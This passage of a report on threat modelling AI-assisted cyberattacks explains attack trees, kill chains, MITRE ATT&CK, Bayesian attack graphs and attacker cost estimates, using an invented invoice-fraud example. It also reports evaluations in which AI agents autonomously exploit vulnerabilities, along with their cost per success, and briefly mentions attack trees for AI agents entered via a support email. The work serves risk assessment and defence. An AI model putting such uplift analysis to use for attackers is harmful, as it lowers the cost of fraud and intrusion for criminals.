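These methods are still used for AI. *MATRA* (2026), for example, describes attack trees for AI agents, with a harmful outcome at the root and specific entry points, such as a support email, at the leaves. In those trees the AI system is the target, whereas in a misuse tree it is one of the attacker's tools.

### Where trees go wrong

The most obvious problem is that the tree may be missing a branch. Schneier recommends passing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, and accepts that someone may still have forgotten an attack. Adding an option to an OR node can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it, so if the leaf values are right, a missing route can only make the target look safer than it is. A missing step at an AND node instead makes an attack look too cheap.

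Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment is poorly suited to AI because it assumes that analysts can broadly identify failures in advance. For misuse, a particular worry is that a new model could let attackers afford a route that analysts had left out as too expensive. It is therefore worth keeping expensive and apparently impossible branches in the tree and reassessing them for each new model.

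Another problem is that attackers may not want the cheapest attack. Jürgenson and Willemson assume instead that an attacker maximises his expected gain, which is the chance of success times the prize, minus his expenses and expected penalties. For our fraudster, we ignore penalties, set the prize at $50,000 and keep the same chances of success as before. Without AI, the forged request brings him 0.06 × $50,000 − $2,000 = $1,000 on average, and the mailbox route 0.10 × $50,000 − $4,500 = $500. With AI, if the model changes only his costs, the figures are $1,900 and $2,450. He would switch to the mailbox even though the forged request is still cheaper, and a payment check on forged requests added after that would not affect him. Bribery would lose him money with or without AI.

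An attacker of this kind may also pay for a backup. In Jürgenson and Willemson's example with the 80% steps, each step costs 1,100 including expected penalties, and success is worth 10,000. One alternative plus the final step has an expected profit of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Trying both alternatives yields 0.768 × 10,000 − 3,300 = 4,380, so the more expensive plan is slightly better.

Other attackers have a fixed budget and want to do as much damage as they can with it. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) gives methods for finding the greatest damage possible at a given cost and the lowest cost of doing a given amount of damage. A fraudster with $3,000 can afford only the forged request without the model, but the model brings the mailbox route within his budget. If a request from a real mailbox can bring in much larger sums, being able to afford that route matters more than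 the $900 he saves on the cheapest attack.

Repeated steps cause errors in cost as well as in probability. Suppose a fraudster needs to know who approves payments and how the chief executive writes. He can get the first from a database for $300 or a stolen mailbox for $200, and the second from the same mailbox or from old letters for $400. The usual rules count the mailbox twice and give a total of $400, but he pays for it only once, so the attack costs $200. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use an example with the same proportions. They also prove that finding the smallest attack in a diagram with shared steps is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. In practice, software can often solve the problem by storing the diagram in a more compact form.

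Whether a repeated step should count twice depends on the step. A fraudster who has broken into a mailbox doesn't have to break in again, but sending a second message takes more work. Mauw and Oostdijk count every repetition, while Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues count each step once, so analysts need to check which convention fits their case.

An ordinary AND node also doesn't specify the order of its steps. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond 2014* that this was a problem from the start, since in one of Schneier's own trees an attacker has to get access to a hard drive before he can read a file on it. Later versions add a *sequential AND* for steps that must follow one another. Suppose the fraudster needs two days for research and five days to arrange an account for the money, and can do both at once. After that, he needs one more day to write the messages. The attack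 takes max(2, 5) + 1 = 6 days. If a model cuts the research to an hour, the attack still takes six days, because arranging the account still takes five. An analyst who added the times would start from eight days and wrongly conclude that the model had saved the fraudster almost two.

Finally, attackers learn from failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If the fraudster learns enough from the first 50 failures to double his chance for the rest, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 78%. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating attempts as independent underestimates the risk for this reason. But defenders learn too, and if a company recognises the first forged invoice and warns its clerks about the next 99, the same assumption overestimates the risk.

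## Attack chains, attack graphs and Bayesian networks

An ordinary attack tree shows which routes are open to an attacker, but not the order in which he takes his steps. An *attack chain* follows a single route and puts its phases in order, from preparation to the attacker's final aim. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed the best-known chain at the arms company Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the idea from the American military's "kill chain", the stages of attacking a target, where a failure at any stage interrupts the whole process. Their version has seven phases:

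1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. **Weaponisation:** he packages malicious software in a form he can deliver, such as a document.
3. **Delivery:** he gets the package to the target, for instance by email.
4. **Exploitation:** his code runs, because of a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. **Installation:** the code gives him lasting access.
6. **Command and control:** the infected machine connects to a server he controls.
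7. **Actions on objectives:** he steals data, causes damage or moves on to other machines.

Defenders can use the chain as a planning tool. Hutchins and colleagues present a table that lists the phases against six kinds of defensive action: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the delivery phase, for example, an alert employee can detect a suspicious email and a filter can deny it entry. An empty cell marks a possible gap in the defences.

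They illustrate this with a group that attacks the same organisation three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In March the group changes its delivery to get round the earlier defences but reuses the exploit, and at least one measure still stops the attempt. By June the defences cover every phase from weaponisation to command and control. Reusing tools saves attackers money but helps defenders recognise later attacks.

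Hutchins and colleagues conclude that one successful measure is enough to break the chain, and that these attackers have no inherent advantage. The first claim is true of a single attempt along a single route. But our invoice fraudster switched to a real mailbox when a payment check made forged requests too expensive, and a chain drawn for the forged request would not show that switch.

### MITRE ATT&CK

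The American non-profit MITRE maintains a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as based on real-world observations. The catalogue divides behaviour into *tactics*, which are the attacker's intermediate goals, and *techniques*, which are ways of achieving them. For instance, initial access is a tactic, and an email attachment aimed at a particular person is one of its techniques. MITRE's *Get Started* lists separate catalogues for business networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, and describes detecting particular techniques as one of the most common uses of ATT&CK.

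Evaluators of AI models can use the chain and the catalogue as checklists. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They concluded that evaluations focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after breaking in), where models also showed significant potential.

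The categories are conventions, and MITRE revises them. In April 2026 it split defence evasion into two tactics, stealth and defence impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). An earlier estimate of a 64% chance of evading defences would be consistent with an 80% chance at each new tactic, but also with 64% at one and 100% at the other. Any ranking of tactics by how much AI helps with them therefore depends partly on how MITRE divides them.

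### The arithmetic of a chain

When an attack needs every step to succeed and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, as at an AND node. An attack with five steps at 80% each succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. An AI model that makes one step certain raises this to 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. A model that raises every step to 90% helps the attacker more, raising the overall chance to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. An evaluator who tests a single skill could therefore miss the risk from a model that helps a little with every step.

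Improving a step raises an attack's chance of success most when that step is weak. Suppose four steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fifth has only 10%, so the attack succeeds 6.6% of the time. Adding ten percentage points to one of the strong steps raises this to 7.3%, while adding them to the weak step raises it to 13%.

The same multiplication helps defenders, because five measures that each stop one attempt in five will together stop about two thirds of attempts. It also compounds errors. If an analyst puts each step of a five-step attack at 72% when the true figure is 80%, the estimate for the whole attack is 19% instead of 33%.

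### When steps succeed or fail together

Two independent steps at 50% each succeed together 25% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the figure is 50%. The general rule covers both cases:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

The last term is the chance of *B* given that *A* has succeeded. It is 50% if the steps are independent and 100% if they always succeed or fail together.

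Success at one step of an attack is often correlated with success at others because they share a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%. Two steps both succeed in 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41% of attempts, and five steps all succeed in about 30%. An analyst who multiplied the averages would get 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% for five steps, which is nearly ten times too low. An AI model can also be a common cause, since the same ability may help with several steps.

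### Several routes to one state

A chain has one route, and a tree sometimes has to repeat a step when routes cross. An *attack graph* avoids this repetition. Its nodes are *states*, which describe what the attacker has achieved so far, and its arrows are actions that lead from one state to another. In 2002, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues published a paper on generating and analysing such graphs automatically.

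Here is a small graph for the invoice fraud, with invented chances of success.

| Action | State before | State after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break into an employee's mailbox | Outside the company | Controls the mailbox | 10% |
| 2. Learn of a real unpaid invoice from a supplier | Outside the company | Knows of the invoice | 20% |
| 3. Find the invoice in the mailbox | Controls the mailbox | Knows of the invoice | 90% |
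| 4. Request a payment as the employee | Controls the mailbox | Has the money | 20% |
| 5. Request payment of the invoice to a new account | Knows of the invoice | Has the money | 30% |

The fraudster has three routes to the money: actions 1 and 4 (2%), actions 1, 3 and 5 (2.7%), and actions 2 and 5 (6%). He can learn of the invoice in two ways, and after that it doesn't matter which one he used. A tree of the same attacks would have to include either action 1 or action 5 twice.

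The graph also shows where help from an AI model would matter. If the model doubled the chance that action 5 succeeds, the best route's chance of success would rise from 6% to 12%. Doubling the chance for action 1 would improve both routes through the mailbox, but the route through the supplier would still be the best, at 6%.

Attack graphs suit attacks that spread from one computer to the next, but Murray and colleagues warn that they become unwieldy at scale and often need strong independence assumptions. A network of 20 computers, each either under the attacker's control or not, has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. Analysts often assume that an attacker never loses access once it is gained, so they can draw one node for each thing the attacker might control instead of one for each combination. This assumption is poor where defenders regularly find and remove intruders.

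A *Bayesian network* is a graph without loops in which each node has a probability that depends on the nodes pointing to it. In a Bayesian attack graph, each node is typically something the attacker may have achieved. Analysts can use the graph to reason backwards from evidence as well as forwards.

Suppose the fraudster tries every action open to him once, and the outcomes are independent. He controls the mailbox in 10% of cases, gets the money in about 9.6%, and does both in 4.2%. If the company discovers a fraudulent payment, the chance that he controls the mailbox therefore rises from 10% to 4.2/9.6 ≈ 44%, which gives the company a much better reason to search its mailboxes.

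### The network in SaferAI's cyber models

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI used Bayesian networks for the nine cyber scenarios described earlier. They considered building an attack tree for one typical computer network in each class of target, but judged this too detailed. A single computer network cannot represent how AI's effects vary across many, and data on specific set-ups are sparse. Experts would also have had to estimate an impractical number of probabilities, and adding dependencies between them risked producing a model that fitted its assumptions too closely.

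They based the steps on ATT&CK, which had fourteen tactics at the time, rather than on Lockheed Martin's seven phases, because the larger set can describe both simple and complex attacks. They included a tactic only if failing at it would clearly stop the attack. They sometimes set the probability of success for reconnaissance and resource preparation to 100%, because an attack doesn't begin until the attacker has done both. Failures at these steps then reduce the number of attempts, and good preparation raises the probability of success at later steps. They sometimes also set defence evasion to 100%, or left it out, to avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

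They split a tactic into techniques only when the split was useful, for example when different AI abilities matter for different techniques. They often kept to broad tactics for state operations, because the methods vary a lot or are unknown. Smaller steps are easier to match to tests of AI models, but they force analysts to name particular methods and leave others out. Experts may also imagine different methods at different steps, in which case the combined figures don't describe a coherent attack.

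Techniques within a tactic combine by the same rules as the branches of an attack tree. If two independent techniques have a 60% and a 50% chance of success, an AND node, where the attacker needs both to succeed, gives 30%. An OR node, where the attacker can try both and needs only one to succeed, gives 80%. A CHOICE node, where the attacker can try only one, gives 60% if he picks the better one.

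Analysts often add a *leak* term to such nodes for routes they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity. The omission makes little difference when the known routes are easy, but it can matter a lot when they are hard. If an OR node has two known routes with 2% and 3% chances of success, the total chance is 4.9%. A 5% leak term would nearly double it, to 9.7%.

All the selected tactics must succeed. If *sᵢ* is success at tactic *i*, the chance of success for the whole attack is:

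P(*s*) = ∏ P(*sᵢ* | *s*₁, …, *sᵢ*₋₁)

This formula is exact even when the steps depend on each other. The team asked experts for something simpler, the chance of each tactic given only the previous tactic and a benchmark score *B*:

P(*sᵢ* | *sᵢ*₋₁, *B*)

They argue that this gives the same overall result because every tactic is necessary. This is correct if completing one tactic implies that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. An expert who considers only the previous tactic may give too low an estimate. With the skilled and unskilled attackers above, someone who has completed one step has an 82% chance of completing another. Using 82% for every later step gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴ ≈ 23% for five steps, but the correct answer is 30%, because someone who has completed four steps is even more likely to be skilled.

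The root node of the network is the benchmark score, which represents the hardest task that an AI model can complete in either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition exercises, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Analysts can enter a known score, or spread the probability over several scores if they are unsure what attackers' models can do. The chance of each step, the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack can depend on the score. The team obtained the numbers for these relationships from experts and from language models playing experts.

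The shared root captures some of the dependence between steps. Suppose a low score means success chances of 20% and 50% at two steps, and a high score means 60% and 90%. If the two scores are equally likely, both steps succeed in (10% + 54%)/2 = 32% of cases. Multiplying the average chances would give 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

Benchmark scores are weaker evidence for some attack steps than for others. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the team assumed that performance on technical tasks is also some evidence of a model's ability to deceive people. That is a large assumption for a scenario such as phishing.

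### Questions this network cannot answer

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network has too few parameters to calculate, in general, the chance that one tactic succeeds given that another has. Suppose tactic *A* has a 50% chance of success, and tactic *B* has a 60% chance if *A* succeeds. The attack needs both, so it succeeds 30% of the time. Nobody has estimated the chance of *B* when *A* fails, because the attack has already failed by then. But without this number, the overall chance of *B* could be anything from 30% to 80%. A defender who sees signs that *B* succeeded can conclude only that the chance *A* succeeded is between 38% and 100%. The fraud graph allowed this kind of inference because it had a probability for every action.

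The network also cannot reliably show how far failed attacks got, because the order of the calculation need not match the order of the attack. It does not show how defenders would respond to AI. It also has no direct link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, so it does not show how a higher chance of success might attract more of them. A company choosing between two defences would need to add at least some of these relationships.

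### Where chains mislead

Real attackers skip phases. For example, an attacker who buys a stolen password may have nothing to weaponise or deliver. If an analyst still multiplies in the probabilities of success for those phases, the attack will look too difficult. Murray and colleagues avoid this by choosing tactics separately for each scenario.

Attackers also repeat phases. An intruder may have to move from one machine to another three times. If each move has an independent 80% chance of success, all three succeed 51% of the time. If the first move has an 80% chance and the same method then works 95% of the time, all three succeed 72% of the time. The team asked experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic, so the experts had to account for such repetitions in their heads.

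Counting only complete attacks can distort estimates of both harm and uplift. In the ransomware scenarios, a gang both steals a company's data and locks its files. Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft succeeds 40% of the time and the locking succeeds in half of those cases. A complete attack costs the victim $1 million, and theft alone costs $500,000. Counting only complete attacks gives an expected harm of 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000, but partial attacks add another $100,000, for a total of $300,000. If AI then made the locking certain, expected harm would rise by a third to $400,000, but a model that ignored partial attacks would show it doubling. This concern is realistic because Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p ransomware group, once known for doing both, now increasingly just steals data.

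The outcome also depends on when defenders detect the attack. A gang caught after copying the data can still demand money, but one caught earlier cannot. AI can therefore help attackers by making the attack faster, even if it makes no step easier. If defenders have a 10% chance each day of noticing an intruder, the intruder has a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten days. If AI shortens the attack to two days, the chance of staying hidden throughout rises to 81%.

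AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own, may also change how an attack moves from one phase to the next. An agent might use the same techniques as a human attacker but pass results between them immediately, or try something else when a step fails. A list of ATT&CK techniques would not show this difference. In the chain of five 80% steps, allowing one independent retry per step raises each step's chance of success to 1 − 0.2² = 96% and the whole attack's from 33% to 82%. That is a larger gain than raising every step to 90% without retries, although the model is no better at any single attempt. Retries also give defenders more chances to notice the attack, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

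Murray and colleagues recognise that AI help with planning could increase the number of capable attackers and the number of attempts. They suggest adding benchmarks aimed more directly at agents, although BountyBench's multistep tasks already test some planning ability.

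## Estimating what an attack costs

Whether anyone attempts an attack depends on its cost as well as its chance of success. The payment example used invented costs, but an analyst has to estimate the costs of a real attack, usually without seeing any attacker's financial records.

| Part of the cost | How to price or bound it |
|---|---|
| Labour and skill | Hours of work times the wage of someone who can do it |
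| Elapsed time | A deadline, or the income the attacker gives up while he waits |
| Tools and computing | Market prices, rental fees, charges for using an AI model |
| Infrastructure | Rent for servers, domains and accounts |
| Access to people or materials | Bribes, purchase prices, or a share of the proceeds |
| Failed attempts | Cost per attempt divided by the chance of success |
| Risk of being caught | Chance of a penalty times what the attacker would pay to avoid it |

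Extra hours don't always make up for missing skill. If a beginner could never do a step himself, the analyst should use the price of hiring someone who can, or treat the skill as a requirement the beginner doesn't meet. Elapsed time also differs from labour. A fraudster who waits five days for a bank account does hardly any work in that time, but the company he is targeting may pay the real supplier before he is ready.

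Some costs can be estimated from prices in criminal markets. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the SaferAI team reports that an exploit for ransomware might cost $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is, although many tools are free. The team also cites a 2021 projection that some ransomware groups have running costs of $100,000 a month, but doubts its usefulness because the source didn't give the groups' size or their role in the business. Firms that rent out ransomware take about 20% of each ransom. Attackers owe this share only if they succeed, so it should be deducted from their gains rather than added to the cost of an attempt.

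The risk of being caught takes the most guesswork to price. If one attempt in 1,000 led to a prison sentence that the fraudster would pay $500,000 to avoid (invented figures), it would add $500 to the cost of each attempt.

### A price for every resource

*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Meland, Sindre and Haga, 2020) proposes a way to organise estimates of attack cost when there is little incident data. It draws a small tree for each of the seven phases of Lockheed Martin's cyber kill chain. The phase is an AND node, which requires all the resources below it, and each resource is an OR node, which requires only one of the alternative ways to get it.

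Resources belong to five classes: skills, physical objects, software and data, small items such as a password or an email address, and actions such as bribing someone. The analyst gives each alternative a cost range and a confidence between 0 and 1. The attack's minimum cost is the sum of the lowest prices of the cheapest alternatives, and its maximum cost is the sum of the highest prices of the most expensive ones.

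For example, the research phase of the invoice fraud might need information about the company and someone to analyse it. With invented figures, the information costs $100 to $200 from a business database or $300 to $500 from a private investigator, and the analysis costs $200 to $400. The phase then costs between $300 ($100 + $200) and $900 ($500 + $400).

The confidence values are harder to interpret. The model averages them over the alternatives for each resource and multiplies the averages, so an attack with 20 resources at 0.9 each gets a confidence of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Meland and colleagues consider it natural that more resources bring more uncertainty. But when analysts add up many independent estimates, some errors cancel, so the total can be proportionally more certain than its parts. The result is best used to compare attacks with a similar number of resources, not as the probability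 that the interval is right.

The main example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart display. The attacker needs a unit to study. The hardware costs $10,000 to $30,000 and a software simulation costs much less, and this choice accounts for most of the range in the estimated cost of the attack. The display isn't connected to a network, so someone has to go aboard or bribe an insider to get the attack onto the ship. That is expensive, and an AI model that writes better code would not reduce the cost.

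The accompanying software then suggests who could carry out the attack by ruling out types of attacker who lack the money, patience, skill or access, or who would not break the law to get a resource. Meland and colleagues first tried matching the total cost to attackers' wealth, but this didn't help much because the richest attacker isn't always the most likely one. Some profiles are debatable. They describe the terrorist as "well funded", but nearly all of the forty terrorist plots behind Zhang's money tiers cost less than $50,000.

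Eight security professionals tried an early version of the software and agreed that seeing the resources an attack requires would raise awareness of the threat. Their feedback is evidence that people can use the method, but nobody compared its estimates with what real attacks cost. Meland and colleagues recommend the method for specific attacks with few alternatives.

### Paying for the failures

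An attacker's successes have to cover the cost of his failures. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt and *p* its chance of success, and assume that attempts are independent and that he continues until one works. He always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and he is back where he started, so his expected total cost *E* satisfies

*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*)*E*, and therefore *E* = *c*/*p*.

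For the forged payment request, we use the success rates from the first section, 1% without the model and 2% with it. Without the model, an attempt costs $2,000, so a success costs $2,000/0.01 = $200,000 on average. With the model, an attempt costs $1,100, so a success costs $1,100/0.02 = $55,000 on average. The model reduces the cost of an attempt by 45% and the cost of a success by 72.5%, because the fraudster also pays for fewer failed attempts.

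A fraudster with a limited budget may run out of money before he succeeds. With $20,000, he can afford ten attempts without the model and has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of at least one success. With the model, he can afford 18 attempts, and his chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 30%.

It also matters when he has to pay. Of the $2,000, he spends $1,000 on receiving the money. A money launderer might instead charge this fee only when a payment arrives, which happens in 2% of attempts without the model and 4% with it. The bank recalls half of these payments, so 1% of attempts succeed without the model and 2% with it. An attempt would then cost an average of $1,000 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $1,020 without the model, or $102,000 per success. With the model, it would cost $100 + 0.04 × $1,000 = $140, or $7,000 per success. The model would now make a success 93% cheaper, although its abilities haven't changed.

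### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable on average when the gain from a success, *G*, is greater than *c*/*p*. If the fraudster pays all his costs on every attempt, the model lowers the smallest payment worth requesting from $200,000 to $55,000. A request for $50,000 still loses money, but the average loss falls from $1,500 per attempt to $100. If a slightly better model raised his chance of success from 2% to 2.5%, he would make $150 per attempt on average. A small uplift can therefore make a crime profitable after a much larger one failed to.

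*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) adds that attackers can choose how much to spend. Suppose another $1,000 of research raises the fraudster's chance of success by one percentage point. This is worth $500 to him if he asks for $50,000 and $2,000 if he asks for $200,000, so the research is worthwhile only for the larger payment. The paper assumes that the attacker gains everything the victim loses. That is roughly true of a stolen payment, but ransomware victims also lose business while their files are locked.

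Cheaper labour also changes which victims are worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an exploit as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Programs with few users are less profitable to attack because the number of victims falls much faster than the development cost. In a hypothetical case, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs $20,000 to develop and earns $1 per user, so the attacker loses $10,000. If AI cut the development cost by 90%, the attacker would make $8,000, and obscurity would no longer protect such programs.

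*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further, arguing that failures hardly constrain such attackers because they can make very many attempts. This is true only if each attempt is cheap enough. An attacker who halves the cost of each attempt but also halves its chance of success gains nothing, and the extra failures may alert defenders.

The profit test suits fraud because the fraudster wants money and can try repeatedly. A state that wants another country's military plans has no sale price to compare with its costs, and a terrorist may value the harm itself. Meland and colleagues set no cost limit for their state-sponsored attacker. If a terrorist group will only try once, whether AI brings one serious attempt within its budget matters more than the average cost of a success. An intelligence agency might use the savings to run more operations. If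 each operation took 20% less staff time, the same people could run 125 instead of 100.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues made attacker cost the centre of Google DeepMind's 2025 framework. They argue that the main cyber risk of frontier AI is that it could drastically cut the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time, money or expertise. They compare their approach to measuring inflation, where statisticians follow the price of a basket of goods. Their basket contains seven types of attack:

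- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

They chose these types based on how common and severe they are and how much AI could help with them. To find the bottlenecks, they used incident records from Mandiant, Google's security company, and a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered thirteen exceptionally high-impact attacks since 2010. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks had two assessors and six had one. A second expert then commented on each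 of the single assessments.

Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into a dollar cost using a salary of $500,000 a year. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of the total.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
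| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, because they add up to about 100%. The appendix implies that the averages cover only the attacks where a phase was a bottleneck, but then no share could be below 10%, and four are. A single case can also dominate these figures. Without the SolarWinds espionage operation, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500.

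The assumed salary affects which phases count as bottlenecks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives an average salary of $125,034 for American penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Suppose an attack needs 100 days of work and, in a separate phase, a $20,000 purchase. At $2,000 a day, roughly Google DeepMind's rate, the purchase is 9% of the total cost and isn't a bottleneck. At $500 a day, roughly the average tester's rate, it is 29% and clearly is one.

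The survey probably also understates the cost of a success. The experts received detailed descriptions of attacks that had worked, so they didn't have to estimate the cost of the failed attempts that an attacker without this knowledge would make. A rule based on spending also misses steps that are cheap but usually fail. For example, the clerk's phone call to the chief executive costs our fraudster nothing, but it stops nine out of ten of the requests that the clerk believes.

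### A ceiling on savings

If a phase accounts for a share *s* of an attack's cost and AI cuts the cost of that phase by a fraction *r*, the cost of the whole attack falls by a fraction *s* × *r*. Even making weaponisation free would cut the cost of the average attack in the survey by only 36%. To make an attack ten times cheaper, AI would have to help with several phases.

When one phase becomes cheaper, the others make up a larger share of the remaining cost. If weaponisation cost nothing, exploitation's share would rise from 9.8% to 15.3%, above the 10% line. An analyst therefore has to look for bottlenecks again after each large saving. The ceiling applies to the cost per attempt, but the cost per success can fall further if AI also raises the chance of success, as it did for the forged payment request.

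Rodriguez and colleagues planned to measure savings with tests aimed at the bottlenecks and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model. The tests would record how long the model takes compared with a human or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. If a model halved the cost of reconnaissance and cut weaponisation by 30%, for instance, the average attack would become about 20% cheaper (0.5 × 19.2% + 0.3 × 35.9%).

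Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 private exercises, each of which required it to find hidden text by hacking, using at most 30 commands. It solved 11: both trivial exercises, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest at avoiding detection (40%) and lowest at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but the model dates from early 2025, so this result is now historical. They also charted potential cost reductions for each phase of an attack, based on how many exercises the model solved rather than on measured savings in time or money. Converting a solve rate into a saving would require knowing what the same exercise would cost a human.

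### What AI agents cost per completed task

Other researchers have measured costs directly. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) gave an early figure for the cost of exploiting flaws that were already public. A run with GPT-4 cost $3.52 and worked 40% of the time, so each success cost $8.80 on average. The paper estimated that a human expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25, but it didn't time any experts doing the work.

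Later estimates of the cost per success vary enormously, mainly because some tests use targets that are known to be vulnerable. *Mako* (2026) describes an agent that worked through 104 website-hacking tasks for $478.99 in model charges, or about $4.61 per solved task. It concludes that the marginal cost of an exploit is negligible. But the benchmark's targets contain known weaknesses, and an attacker who picks real websites may pay for many runs that find nothing.

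Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the cost of such a search in October 2025. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold and transfer money. None had a known flaw, and the team tested them only in simulation. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each. Only two found a way to steal money, so each success cost $1,738. That is 377 times the *Mako* figure, although *Mako* used different models and targets. The average simulated theft was worth $1,847, which leaves a profit of $109 per success.

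Two successes are too few to establish that such attacks are profitable. The 95% confidence interval for the true cost per success runs from about $500 to $14,000. The profit figure also excludes the labour of building the agent and the risk of being caught. However, the team used only simple filters to choose the contracts, and they expect attackers to save money by skipping more of the unpromising ones. They also found that newer Claude models exploited the same contracts with about two thirds fewer tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) than models from six months earlier. The cost of a search won't necessarily fall as quickly, because most of that cost comes from runs that fail.

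The choice of model can decide whether an agent earns more than it costs. In *BountyBench* (2025), agents looked for flaws in 40 real cases for which companies had paid rewards. An agent using Claude 3.7 cost $202.78 and found flaws worth $1,025 in rewards, while one using OpenAI's o3 at high effort cost $367.71 and found nothing. A criminal might earn more or less than the reward from the same flaw. A higher price doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 cost five cents per case to detect flaws in smart contracts. In a separate test of exploiting such flaws, it scored 0.37, not far behind the leading model, GPT-5.5, at 0.44.

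Lin and colleagues compared agents directly with people by giving ten professionals and several agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines. They ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. The version that finished second overall cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 they give for a professional. The cheaper version, at $18.21 an hour, finished seventh.

Cost per valid finding is more favourable to the agents. Over the ten hours that counted, it was about $66 for the second-placed version and $30 for the cheaper one. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, which comes to $87 per finding at $60 an hour, or $290 at the flat $2,000 each was actually paid. However, the findings varied in difficulty and seriousness, and the agents' costs exclude the researcher who watched them throughout. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions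 they would normally have blocked.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, reports that an agent's cost per success first falls and then rises as its spending limit increases. The cost falls at first because the agent has time to finish more tasks, and rises later because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and about 8% of its tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

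In "The Last Ones", one of AISI's longest tests, an attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database on a simulated company network (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview at first completed it in three of ten attempts. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, used this rate to estimate a cost of roughly $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625, assuming 14 hours of work and certain success. By May 2026, AISI had reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the test in six of ten attempts. If its runs cost the same, Bowley's method would now give about $1,450 to $1,750 per success, no more than the human expert. These estimates exclude the cost of breaking in or avoiding detection, because the attacker in this test starts with access to an undefended network.

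## Measuring uplift in experiments

An AI agent that completes a 32-step attack on its own clearly has dangerous skills, but a threat model for misuse must also estimate how much better an attacker does with the AI than without it. So far, this report has used invented success rates for the invoice fraudster to make that comparison. Researchers look for real figures in three main ways.

| Method | What the researchers do | What a threat model can take from it |
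|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Give the model questions or tasks and score its answers | Which steps the model can do, and how this changes with each new model |
| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to play the attacker with the model's help | Which pathways deserve attention, and what mistakes the model makes |
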